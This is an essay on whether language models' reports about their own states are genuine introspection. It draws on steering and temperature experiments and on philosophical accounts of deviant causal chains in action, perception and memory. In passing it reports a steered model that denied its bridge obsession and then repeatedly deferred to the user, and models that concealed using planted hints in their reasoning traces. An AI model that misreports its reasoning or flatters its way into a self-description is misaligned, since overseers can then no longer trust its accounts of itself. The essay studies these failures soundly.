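# Deviant causal chains in language models' reports about themselves

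## How a model's report about itself can be true for the wrong reason

A self-report is a statement in which a language model, a computer program that continues text, describes its own states, processes or dispositions. For example, a model may tell a user that it is unsure of an answer, that it belongs to a certain family of programs, or that it keeps coming back to one subject. Many self-reports are false, which is a familiar problem. A less familiar problem is that a self-report can be true, and even owe its truth to the state it describes, but still have come about in a way that does not look like self-knowledge. Philosophers call this pattern a deviant causal chain, in which the right cause produces the right effect, but by a path that disqualifies the effect from being an action, a perception, a memory or a piece of self-knowledge. The standard example is Donald Davidson's climber,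 whose wish to be rid of the man on his rope unnerves him so much that he loses his grip.

In May 2024, Anthropic put an altered version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet online for a day. It had found a combination of artificial neurons that became active whenever the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge, and had turned up the strength of that combination. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the altered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, and wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge when asked for a love story. Changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal workings is called steering.

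Suppose a user asks the steered model whether it has any preoccupations. The model rereads the conversation, finds a bridge in every answer, and replies that it seems to be preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge. The reply is correct, and the steering caused it, since without the steering there would have been no bridges to find. But anyone who read the conversation could have reached the same conclusion in the same way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions a model that recognises its obsession after a few sentences as an example of something useful that falls short of introspection.

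### How a model comes to read its own words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each run, called a forward pass, it takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers that the network's layers produce during the pass are its activations. An internal state here means a property of the computation, such as a pattern of activations; the term implies nothing about consciousness. After each pass, the software picks one token according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and starts the next pass. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high one it picks unlikely tokens more often.

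A model's context window is the text it can look back on while it writes. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. The user's messages and the model's own answers accumulate in the window, and Anthropic's *Context windows* puts its capacity at up to a million tokens. Many models also write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads this text as it writes the answer, whether or not the user sees it.

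When a model that has written three sentences about a bridge starts the fourth, its context contains those sentences and whatever the user has written. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that one model could therefore receive another's conversation history and continue as if it had been the speaker all along. If a model can learn something about itself from the words in its context window alone, a different model given the same words could learn it too.

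### Accuracy, grounding and route

A self-report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Even if it does depend on that state, it may do so through the wrong causal route.

A report is accurate if it matches the state it describes. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a conversation posted by the GitHub user riceissa (2024), the steered Claude's first reports were inaccurate. Asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, the model answered that it was not, and then denied that it had kept mentioning it. Many turns later, after the user pointed out yet another mention, it conceded that it could not resist mentioning the bridge. That report was accurate, but it is unclear whether the model reached it by reading its own answers or by agreeing with the user, who had just accused it. The model told the user "You're absolutely right" four times in a short conversation.

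A report is grounded when it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model describing itself as a transformer-based language model. (The transformer is the network design behind most current language models.) The description is correct, but the model gives it because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, compare this to a person who has read in a popular psychology book that people generally rely on a certain mental shortcut. That person can correctly guess that they are relying on it now without noticing it in their own thinking. Morris and Plunkett are mainly concerned with experiments. Training a model to take risks may separately teach it to call itself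 a risk-taker, in which case the report matches the disposition although neither causes the other.

A model can report its internal state accurately without basing the report on that state, as *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers trained small models to report numbers from inside their own computation, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular token. On text the models had not seen before, the reports closely followed the true values. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value mid-computation and compared the report with the new value. For neurons in late layers, the match fell to chance at all but the last positions in the text. Reports on neurons in early layers did better, with correlations as high as 0.86 when the token was close to the question. For much of the network,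 then, the models had learned to estimate the neuron's value from other signals that normally accompany it, which a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed. Including overwritten values in the training fixed most of the failure.

Even after grounding is settled, the route, which is the causal path from the state to the report, remains an open question. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while they steered it towards the topic of human body positions. In the published transcript, the model advises the user to stand with feet together and count the zaps, moves on to sitting, and then breaks off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" Explicit restarts occurred in 7.4% of this model's steered answers and in none of 7,892 unsteered answers, so the steering plainly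 caused them.

To find out how, the researchers switched the steering off and placed the openings of steered answers in the model's own turn, as if it had just written them. The model corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. Reading the off-topic text was enough to prompt self-correction, and the steering seems, if anything, to have made it less likely.

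"I made a mistake" is a limited self-report because it concerns an answer rather than a preoccupation, but the same reasoning applies to a model's report that it is preoccupied with the bridge. In ordinary use, the text varies with the model's state, so a report based on the text also varies with the state and counts as grounded. If an experimenter kept the text fixed and switched the steering off, the model would presumably give the same report, which would then be false. Whether such a report passes a test for grounding therefore depends on whether the experimenter lets the text change with the state.

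### Five ways to arrive at a true self-report

| How the report arises | Example | What carries the state's influence | Does the report depend on the present state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact learned in training | "I am a transformer" | Nothing; the answer comes from training | No |
| Direct translation | A push towards the word "love" ends in "I am thinking about love" | The choice of the next word | Yes |
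| Self-inference from earlier answers | A model finds bridges in all its answers and reports a preoccupation with bridges | The words of those answers | Yes, so far as the words reflect the state |
| Reading one's own chain of thought | A model drafts a sentence in hidden working, finds it wild, and reports a high temperature | The words of the working | Yes, so far as the working reflects the state |
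| Stored-state retrieval | A model names which of ten tokens researchers altered internally, though the text is unchanged | Activations kept from earlier positions | Yes |

In Lindsey's "love" example, researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that drive it to say the word "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the stimulation then makes it choose "love" as the next word. The finished sentence is accurate, at least if a push towards a word counts as thinking about it. It is also grounded, since a push towards "war" would have produced a different sentence. The model didn't rely on reading its own earlier text, because it had written nothing about love. But it registered nothing about its own condition before it produced the word. This is direct translation, in which a state comes out as a word that happens to describe it.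 Requiring the causal route to stay inside the model is therefore not enough to exclude every suspicious case.

The bridge case involves self-inference, and Comșa and Shanahan studied a version of this with temperature. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At the low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At the high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered HIGH. Temperature changes the token probabilities after the rest of the computation is finished, so it affects the activations only through the tokens it helped to select. Without outside help, a model therefore has to infer its temperature from the text.

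Comșa and Shanahan note that the same reasoning could take place in an inner monologue that the user never sees. The user would then get a verdict without the evidence behind it, and the report would look much more like the product of inward observation than it is. A chain of thought also differs from an earlier answer in that it can be part of how the model gets its result. This is plausibly the case when a model works through a sum in writing, so when the model reads that writing back, it may be consulting part of the process and not only a product of it.

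Stored-state retrieval is possible because a transformer keeps some of what it computed at earlier tokens in its KV cache and uses it when producing later ones. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then removed the steering and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The wording was the same with or without an injection, so the model could not infer the answer from it. With a plain question, the probability of a "yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document on how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The example in the table comes from *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou, Sun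 and colleagues (2026). They took the answer from the first token of the reply, before the model had written anything it could use as evidence. The three models they tested picked the right position out of ten in 44 to 66% of trials on average.

### Why the route matters

A report that a model infers from text goes wrong when the text misleads. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the elephant experiment with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, varying the instructions as well as the temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. The request had determined the style of the sentence, and the models inferred the temperature from that style.

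A chain of thought can mislead by omission. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A model that consulted such a trace to explain its answer would also leave out the hint. Facts a model learns about itself in training have a different weakness. Morris and Plunkett stress that no training can cover every situation, so a model that has merely learned that it is cautious may keep saying so in situations where it is not.

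Even when the text is a good guide, a report inferred from it tells a careful reader little that is new. People usually have privileged access to their own states, meaning they can learn about them in a way that outsiders cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this with hunger, which a person can notice without watching themselves walk to the fridge. Song and colleagues illustrate the absence of privileged access with a person whose temperature is taken by an experimenter while they sleep. The person wakes, reads the thermometer, and reports a fever. The report is correct and the fever caused it, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

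A second experiment tested whether models judged their own temperature better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence. They did not, and accuracy was no better than chance in either condition. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model can infer its temperature only from the text. The result leaves open how well models judge states that their activations do carry.

Researchers disagree about which of these routes amount to introspection. Comșa and Shanahan accept any accurate self-report that is causally linked to the state it describes, even if the link runs through the model's own text. Lindsey requires, among other things, that the state influence the report without passing through the model's sampled outputs, a condition known as internality. Song and colleagues instead require privileged access, which they define as a process more reliable than any an outsider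 could use with the same amount of computation or less. Others doubt that reliable self-inference is deviant, since on some accounts people discover their own thoughts in much the same way, by attending to what they say and do.

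## Deviant causal chains in action, perception and memory

The problem of deviant causal chains comes from the philosophy of action, where Donald Davidson claimed that people's reasons cause their actions. When he made the claim in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that a reason makes an action intelligible without being its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains Davidson's answer with a man named Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, which would be a good reason to go, even if it isn't why he went. According to Davidson, the difference can only be that the wish for a haircut caused Larry to go and the wish for cream soda didn't.

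Ten years later, in *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson used the case of the unnerved climber to show that an intentional action can't be defined as a bodily movement caused by a belief and a desire that make sense of it. The climber wanted to be rid of the other man and knew that he could do this by loosening his hold. This belief and desire would have explained the movement if he had let go on purpose. Instead they unnerved him and so caused his hold to loosen, though he never chose to let go.

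Replacing the desire with an intention does not solve the problem. Keil (2007) points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the climber may decide to let go and then lose control of his hands because the decision has shaken him.

### Deviance before and after the movement

In the climber's case, the chain goes wrong between the state of mind and the movement, but it can also go wrong after the movement. Davidson borrowed an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman acted, since he aimed and pulled the trigger on purpose. He wanted the victim dead and his shot caused the death, yet most people would hesitate to say he killed the victim intentionally.

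*Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation* (Barry 2009) gives two examples in which Robyn wants to get her cat off the windowsill by waving a hand in its face. In the first, she remembers how violently the cat can lash out, her hand starts to shake, and the cat jumps down at the sight. In the second, she waves as she meant to, but the wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan, which frightens the cat before it notices her hand. Robyn's shaking hand corresponds to the climber's loosened grip, and the falling fan corresponds to the pigs.

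These cases differ in whether the deviation comes before or after the agent acts, not in whether it occurs inside or outside the body. Keil cites an example of Ralf Stoecker's in which a clumsy would-be doctor injects himself with a useless remedy for nausea. The needle hurts so much that he vomits, and this cures him. The deviation occurs inside his body but after he has acted, so the case is of the same kind as the one with the pigs.

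An obvious response to the pigs example is that the gunman planned to kill with a bullet. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser therefore require that an agent acting intentionally follow a plan and, roughly, that events not diverge much from what the agent had reason to expect. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that adding detail to the plan doesn't solve the problem, because an accident can still fit the more detailed plan. Suppose the gunman plans to kill his victim by hitting her in the chest. He does hit her there, but she is wearing a bullet-proof vest, and she dies because the impact throws her onto a knife. If the plan also took the vest into account, another accident could still fit it, and the plan would soon be more detailed than any people have in mind when they act. Hardly anything happens exactly as planned, so the theory also needs a criterion for which departures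 matter.

Appealing to plans does little to solve the climber case, because people seldom have a plan for how to open their hands. Myles Brand required that no event come between the mental cause and the start of the bodily process. This excludes the climber's nervousness, but Keil objects that it also excludes many ordinary actions, since a gap between a decision and a movement does not normally stop the movement from being intentional.

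### Lewis on seeing

Causal theories of perception have the same difficulty. On a simple version, a person sees if the scene before their eyes causes a visual experience that matches it. Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, imagines someone facing a wizard who is casting a spell. The spell causes a random hallucination, which happens to be of a wizard casting a spell. In another example, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that produce the experience of a certain landscape whenever a light meter on his head registers enough light. By chance, he is facing such a landscape on a bright day. In both cases the scene causes a matching experience, but the person does not see the scene.

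Lewis thinks that excluding these cases by requiring the normal process, in which light reaches the retina and signals travel up the optic nerve, would also exclude genuine cases of seeing. If a few people's visual systems turned out to work on quite different principles, nobody would conclude that they were blind. A prosthetic eye made of a small camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain would let a blind person see, even if it barely resembled a natural eye.

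According to Lewis, the wizard's victim lacks a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence, that is, of how the experience would have varied with the scene. Lewis states the pattern for a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses so that each scene belongs to exactly one. Any scene in the class would have caused a closely matching experience, and any two scenes from different subclasses would have caused different experiences. Lewis requires the experiences to differ because seeing is a capacity to tell things apart. An experience of total darkness matches every pitch-dark scene equally well, but it does not distinguish one from another.

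Lewis expects borderline cases because the class can be larger or smaller, the subclasses more or fewer, and the match closer or looser. He also denies that a process has to work often to count as sight. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire may produce meaningless splotches nearly all the time and still give real sight when the wire makes contact. But a long run of accurate hallucinations would still be hallucinations.

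The dependence also has to run from the scene to the experience. In another example, a computer predicts a man's hallucinations from earlier states of his brain and lights up a screen in front of him to match. His experience always agrees with what is on the screen, but the screen contributes nothing to the experience, because the earlier brain states produce both the experience and the display.

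Lewis's own hard case involves a censor. A man's eyes work perfectly and give him an accurate experience of what is in front of him, but a censor stands ready to give him exactly this experience if the scene would produce a different one. Since the scene happens to produce it, the censor does nothing. Lewis concludes that the man does not see, because he could not have told this scene from any other.

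Bruce Le Catt, a pen name of Lewis's, replied in *Censored Vision* (1982) that the man does see, and proposed testing the dependence one step at a time. If the scene had been different, the signal partway along the visual pathway would have been different. If that signal alone had been different, with the scene and the idle censor as they are, the experience would have been different too. Each step therefore depends on the one before, although the experience does not depend on the scene. I find Le Catt's verdict more natural, since an idle censor seems a poor reason to deny that the man sees. If it is right, changing the cause and finding the effect unchanged does not prove that the process is of the wrong kind.

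Another way to exclude accidental matches is to ask which details of the cause made a difference to the effect. In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell borrows Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet triangle, the proportional cause is that the triangle is red, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. McDonnell applies this to Christopher Peacocke's case of a drugged man standing among redwoods, whose scent makes him hallucinate redwoods arranged exactly like the real ones around him. The arrangement of the trees is not a proportional cause of his experience, because any source of the scent would have had the same effect. Similarly, the thought of deliberately harming someone unnerved the climber, and the details about ropes and grips made no difference.

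McDonnell's proposal also covers knowledge. A man in Japan reads the headline "Earthquake in Japan!" and comes to believe, correctly, that there has been a recent earthquake. The newspaper is thirty years old, but today's earthquake shook it loose from the stand where he found it. The earthquake helped to cause his belief, though anything else that dislodged the paper would have produced the same belief. A problem for the proposal is that people accept many disproportionate causes. Hemlock killed Socrates, even though other poisons would have killed him too. McDonnell suggests that a theory of action or perception could require proportional causes without claiming that all causes are proportional. Such a theory would still need to show that this requirement doesn't rule out ordinary actions, whose causes may also contain more detail than the movement needed.

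### Peacocke's differential explanation

Peacocke's own condition, from *Holistic Explanation* (1979), is close to Lewis's but puts the weight on the laws that connect cause and effect. He called it differential explanation. Let *P* be a property of the cause and *Q* a property of the effect. The cause's having *P* differentially explains the effect's having *Q* if it is a part of the explanation that cannot be left out, and if the laws used in the explanation supply a function *f* that fixes *Q* from *P*:

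*Q* = *f*(*P*)

For example, suppose that someone intends to raise an arm by a certain number of centimetres, and their nerves and muscles work so that it rises about that far. The content of the intention then determines the size of the movement. By contrast, the climber's grip would have given way in the same manner even if he had intended to open only his left hand or to let the rope slide slowly.

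This condition allows two different causes to have the same effect. A stricter condition would require the function to be one-to-one, so that different causes always had different effects and one could in principle infer the cause from the effect. Le Catt credits Peacocke with distinguishing between recovering such information in a single jump and recovering it step by step, and bases the amended account of seeing partly on that distinction.

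It matters how finely the effect has to follow the cause. Markus Schlosser argued that the climber does not act, because his intention does not cause the movement in virtue of its content, given that nervousness has no content to pass on. Di Nucci replies that the content still made a difference. The climber grew nervous because he intended to drop a man. If he had intended to have a drink after the climb, he would have stayed calm and held on. So even here, a crude function maps murderous intentions to a slack grip and harmless ones to a firm grip. Peacocke's condition excludes the climber only if it requires a correspondence over a range of ways of letting go, and then, as with Lewis, how wide the range must be has no sharp answer.

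### A second person in the chain

Peacocke also described a case in which the causal chain is deviant even though the movement corresponds very finely to the intention. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from the patient's brain and stimulates the nerves that produce the intended movement. If the patient had intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one. Peacocke denied that the patient acts, because people must originate their own actions. He therefore added a proviso that the chain "should not run through the intentions of another person".

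A case in John Bishop's *Natural Agency* (1989) makes the proviso look too strong. An assistant intentionally holds together two wires that bridge a gap in a patient's nerves. The patient could not move without this help, so the causal chain runs through another person's intentional action. Yet the patient surely moves their own arm. Lewis considered a similar question about sight. He admitted that a prosthetic eye is less convincing if some of its parts have wills of their own and cooperate because they want to, but he saw no real need to exclude such an eye.

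Bishop tried to distinguish the two cases by their feedback. When people move, information about the position of their limbs normally returns to the brain and helps to correct the movement. The patient still receives this information in the case of the assistant, but in the other case it presumably goes to the neurophysiologist, who then regulates the movement. Bishop's final definition of a basic intentional action requires the agent's intention to cause the behaviour through a mechanism sensitive to what the agent intends. If the mechanism involves feedback that returns to anyone's central mental processes, it must return to the agent's.

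*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that this does not solve the problem. In its version of the case, the neurophysiologist also relays the feedback to the patient, just as the assistant's wires might. Both brains then receive the feedback, so Bishop's condition no longer distinguishes the cases. In another example, mirrors and fake images give an agent misleading visual feedback. If her movement happens to match her intention, she satisfies Bishop's conditions by accident. Bishop could require the information to come from the movement itself, but he would then need to explain when information comes from its source in the right way.

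My guess is that the neurophysiologist troubles us because they decide each time whether to do what the patient intends, whereas the assistant holds the wires the same way whatever the patient intends. If the neurophysiologist relayed every intention without considering it, and returned all the feedback, it would be harder to say how their role differed from that of a slow nerve.

### Guidance and control

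In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt held that a person acts when a movement is under that person's guidance while it happens, and thought it a mistake to look for the answer in what comes before the movement. Frankfurt explains guidance as a readiness to make adjustments if something threatens to push the behaviour off course, even if none are ever made. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but is still guiding the car if prepared and able to intervene.

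This explains the climber's case well, since he has lost the ability to correct what his hands are doing. Di Nucci extends it to the pigs, which the gunman could not control either, and argues that both examples are persuasive because control is missing. He concludes that philosophers should define action by control instead of trying to repair the causal theory. Mele objects that the driver is content with the coasting only because he has some desire or intention about it, and that this desire or intention may well be among the causes of the coasting. Di Nucci thinks that an intention to get home is enough to make sense of the driver's behaviour, and that Mele would have to show that an intention to coast is necessary.

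The appeal to guidance works less well for events outside the agent's body. Keil makes this point against John Searle, who wanted the intention to remain effective throughout an action. A bullet flies too fast for anyone to correct its path, so an ordinary marksman cannot guide it in Frankfurt's sense, though he can kill someone on purpose. Di Nucci nonetheless requires control over the bullet, and supports this with an example. A gunman's shot reaches its target only because an invisible superhero takes hold of the bullet and steers it along exactly the path the gunman had planned. It does seem wrong to credit the gunman with that killing. But if the superhero merely watches an accurate shot go by, the case resembles that of Lewis's censor, and Di Nucci suggests that both the gunman and the superhero may have guidance.

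Appealing to control also risks circularity. Bishop insisted that a causal theory of action must not refer to control without explaining it, because controlling something seems to be a way of acting. Frankfurt's notion of guidance partly avoids this problem, since the driver has guidance without doing anything. But Frankfurt still has to explain what makes a capacity for adjustment the driver's own because, as he recognised, some mechanisms regulate movements in a person's body without the person guiding them.

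### The exercise of a competence

Ernest Sosa proposes in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) that a success belongs to the person who achieves it when it manifests that person's competence. In his standard example, an archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. It can be both and still owe its success to luck, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt when it is accurate because it is adroit. He likewise takes knowledge to be belief that is true because the believer is competent.

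The account handles cases of skilled people succeeding by accident well. The climber may be excellent at handling ropes, but his slack grip does not manifest that ability. The account also explains a case of Barry's in which a hopeless basketball player throws wildly, and an onlooker collapses with laughter and falls against the switch of a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Mele and Moser had already included skill in their definition, under which an action can count as intentional despite an unexpected course of events if it manifests a suitably reliable skill.

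But skill can also cause success in a deviant way. Suppose the wind blows an archer's arrow off course, and a bystander is so impressed by the archer's technique that he moves the target into the arrow's path. The arrow hits because the archer is skilled, yet the hit does not manifest that skill. The word "manifests" is therefore needed to exclude deviant cases, much as "in the right way" was for Davidson. Sosa accepts something like this, and argues in *Judgment and Agency* (2015) that people can understand from examples what it is to manifest a competence, without further analysis.

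### Remembering and learning again

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher found deviant chains in memory in *Remembering* (1966). They argued that someone who remembers an event must have experienced it, must now represent it with some accuracy, and must do so because of that experience. Michaelian and Robins write in *Beyond the Causal Theory?* that their theory came to dominate the philosophy of memory.

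Martin and Deutscher argue that a person can remember something without realising it. They describe a painter who believes he is inventing a farmyard scene but is reproducing, in detail, one he saw as a child. They count this as remembering because the old experience explains the picture. It is harder to say what kind of explanation remembering requires.

Their most important example concerns Kent, who has an accident and tells his friend Gray all about it. A second accident then destroys Kent's memory of the first, and Gray tells him what he had once told Gray. Kent eventually forgets this conversation too, and when he describes the first accident, he thinks he is remembering it. His description is accurate, and his original experience is one of its causes, because he could have told Gray nothing without that experience. But he relearned what happened from Gray and does not remember the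 accident itself.

Kent's case is a problem for any theory that requires only the right pattern of dependence. If the accident had gone differently, Kent would have told Gray a different story and heard that story back. Peacocke's proviso about other people's intentions might exclude this case, but it would not exclude one in which Kent relearned the facts from his own diary, since a diary has no intentions and would preserve the story as accurately as Gray did.

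Martin and Deutscher considered but rejected a requirement that the causal chain stay inside the body, because they could imagine creatures who remember as well as people do but who carry a metal box and can remember nothing without it. Such creatures would still remember, much as Lewis's patient with a prosthetic eye would still see. They required instead a memory trace, a state that the original experience leaves behind and that later helps to produce the recollection. *Beyond the Causal Theory?* explains that the trace is required partly to distinguish remembering from relearning. Martin and Deutscher added that the trace's structure must correspond to that of the experience, as a gramophone record's groove corresponds to the music. Kent's experience may once have left such a trace, but his present account comes from what Gray told him.

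The metal box and the diary are hard to tell apart on this account, because both are outside the body and preserve information from the experience. The natural distinction is that the creature's recollections draw on the box directly, whereas Kent has to read the diary and understand it as anyone else would. A creature that had to read its box's contents on a display would seem much more like Kent. Kourken Michaelian raised a more general doubt about traces in *Mental Time Travel* (2016). He argued that people build their memories out of information from many sources, and that remembering an event needs a reliable process of reconstruction but no causal link to the experience of that event.

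### "In the right way"

The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of action finds no agreed solution to the problem of deviant causal chains. Some philosophers explain an action by its goal and deny that this is a causal explanation, but Barry argues that they face the same problem, because a goal can also explain behaviour in the wrong way. For example, the hopeless basketball player intends his throw to put the ball through the hoop, and it does.

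Davidson held that an action had to come about "in the right way", but he despaired of saying what that way was. He thought a complete statement of it would amount to a strict law, under which certain mental conditions always led to a certain kind of intentional action, and he believed no such laws could connect mental states with physical events. People interpret one another's beliefs and desires as parts of a larger whole that has to make reasonable sense, and he thought this way of describing people could not fit into laws without exceptions.

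Keil defends this pessimism but also asks what deviant chains deviate from. He argues that they do not deviate from the course of nature, because nature has no right or wrong ways of bringing things about. He compares them to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. More surprisingly, he denies that deviant chains conflict with any particular element of the agent's plan. The gunman had not thought about pigs, so he had no intention to kill without them. Plans leave details open, just as Flaubert's novel leaves open whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, and people cannot foresee how those details will turn out.

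Keil answers that a deviant chain departs from the course of events that would have matched the agent's intention as the agent can specify it afterwards. Once the gunman knows about the pigs, he can say that he didn't mean to do it like that. Keil does not regard this as a change of mind, because the gunman's earlier state already determined what he would have said if someone had warned him. Keil adopts Christoph Lumer's test, under which a surprise matters if the agent would have acted differently had they known about it. A footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper's hand on its way into the net would have kicked the ball the same way, so the goal was intentional.

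Keil himself says that none of this rescues the causal theory. A judgement made after the action cannot have caused it, and the states that did cause it were too unspecific to exclude the pigs. His answer also depends on an intention that can be made more specific, so it is hard to apply to perception and memory. The man who hallucinates a wizard did not intend to see one in some other way, and Kent may be content with how he got his story.

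## The view that a causal link through the model's own text is enough

Comșa and Shanahan defend the most permissive view of self-reports. Under what they call a lightweight definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process leads from that state or mechanism to the report.

A model that infers its preoccupation with bridges from its own answers meets the definition, and on this view that causal route is not deviant. A model that has only learned to call itself a transformer does not meet the definition.

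### Why the definition omits immediacy and privileged access

Philosophers have traditionally credited introspection with two features that this definition leaves out. Introspection is supposed to be immediate, meaning that nothing outside the mind comes between a person and the state they are aware of. Sight, by contrast, depends on the outside world, and the sense of where one's limbs are depends on the body. Introspection is also supposed to give a person privileged access to their own mind, since everyone else has to rely on outward signs, which can mislead them.

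Comșa and Shanahan omit both features because it is controversial whether even people have them. Gilbert Ryle and Peter Carruthers have defended versions of a rival view, on which people understand themselves much as they understand others. They may interpret what they have just done, imagine what they would do next, or talk to themselves about the situation. Comșa and Shanahan take no side on human introspection, and they allow that models might have a more immediate kind. But a definition that fits one substantial family of theories about people seems a reasonable starting point for machines.

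### A poem and a temperature setting

In their first case study, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model produced six lines in rhyming couplets and a six-step account of how it had written them, from brainstorming to revision. The last step in the account was reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the wording until it felt right. The model could not read anything aloud, and it did not write out any working before it answered, so it had no drafts to adjust.

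A charitable reader could find some truth in the other steps. Thinking about the characteristics of elephants might correspond to activations that represent those characteristics. Choosing a rhyme scheme might correspond to the rhyme in the first two lines, which did influence the later lines. Comșa and Shanahan still reject the report because they find imitation a better explanation. The training data contains many people's descriptions of their own thinking, which the model could have imitated whatever was going on inside it. A report from the older Gemini 1.0 about a different poem supports their view, since it again describes reading the poem aloud several times and making small changes until it felt just right.

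For the second case, they chose a property that people do not have, so that the model could not simply copy a human report. This was the sampling temperature. Before the software picks a token, the model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ. The temperature *T* then determines how strongly differences between the scores affect the probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

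If one token scores 2 points higher than another, it is about 55 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 4 times as likely at 1.5. Comșa and Shanahan used 0.5 as the low temperature and 1.5 as the high one, on a scale from 0 to 2. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature for each conversation, so the model cannot have learned the current temperature in training.

They needed several attempts to get a report. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. They then told the model that it had a temperature setting and asked whether this was high or low. At 0.5, it answered correctly that the setting was relatively low, citing the consistency and accuracy of its recent responses. At 1.5, the same prompt produced no estimate. The model denied having such a parameter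 directly and rambled about "shadow parameters". The success at 0.5 is doubtful, since the published exchange contains no earlier responses for the model to have judged.

Comșa and Shanahan therefore asked the model to write a sentence about elephants first, so that it would have some text to judge. With this prompt, the model judged its temperature to be LOW after writing a plain fact about elephants and HIGH after writing a sentence about stampeding hordes. They count these answers as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the style of each sentence and the model reasoned from the style to its answer.

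The method fails in two of the further samples at the high temperature setting, where the model answers LOW. In one, the model had written that all montane African elephants prefer the grassland "ecobiome", and it called this sentence short and simple. The mistake is understandable if the model is judging its own sentence, because a sentence can come out plain even at a high temperature. Comșa and Shanahan meant their examples to clarify a concept, not to measure an ability, and Song and colleagues later found accuracy no better than chance.

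Researchers can follow this route, which is part of its appeal. Comșa and Shanahan contrast it with a proposal to train models to answer questions about themselves, in the hope that a general capacity for introspection emerges. If that worked, researchers might have evidence of a "mysterious" faculty without being able to trace how a state led to a report. The route through text could also support reports about more than temperature. A model could answer a question several times out of the user's sight, measure how similar the answers were, and report how certain it was based on that. The similarity would provide information about the model that a single answer might not.

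### Information that a system can act on

Another liberal definition focuses on what self-knowledge is for. *What forms could introspective systems take?* (Kammerer and Frankish, 2023) counts a process as introspection if it gives a cognitive system information about the mental states it is in at that moment, in a form that the system could use for "online behavioural control", which means regulating what the system is doing now. For example, a person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument can walk away. The system doesn't have to use the information, as long as it could.

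The definition does not specify a causal route. Kammerer and Frankish compare a mercury thermometer, which responds directly to the temperature around it, with a weather app, whose pixels depend on the temperature outside through a long series of steps. They think introspection could resemble either. They also imagine people who cannot detect their emotions directly but have an unconscious system that monitors their behaviour. When this system registers a raised voice, rapid gestures and the frightened reactions of others, it makes them see the colour red. These people learn that they are angry from the outward effects of their anger, but they are still introspecting because they can use what they learn to control themselves.

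Kammerer and Frankish start from such a broad definition because a narrower one might build in assumptions about human minds. Bats and snakes perceive the world in ways that people do not, and other minds might know themselves in equally unfamiliar ways.

The Llama model that broke off its muddled explanation of probability fits this definition fairly well, if its states count as mental in the broad sense that Kammerer and Frankish intend. It read its own text and changed course within the same answer. But a verdict of HIGH in the last line of a response can affect the model's behaviour only if the conversation continues.

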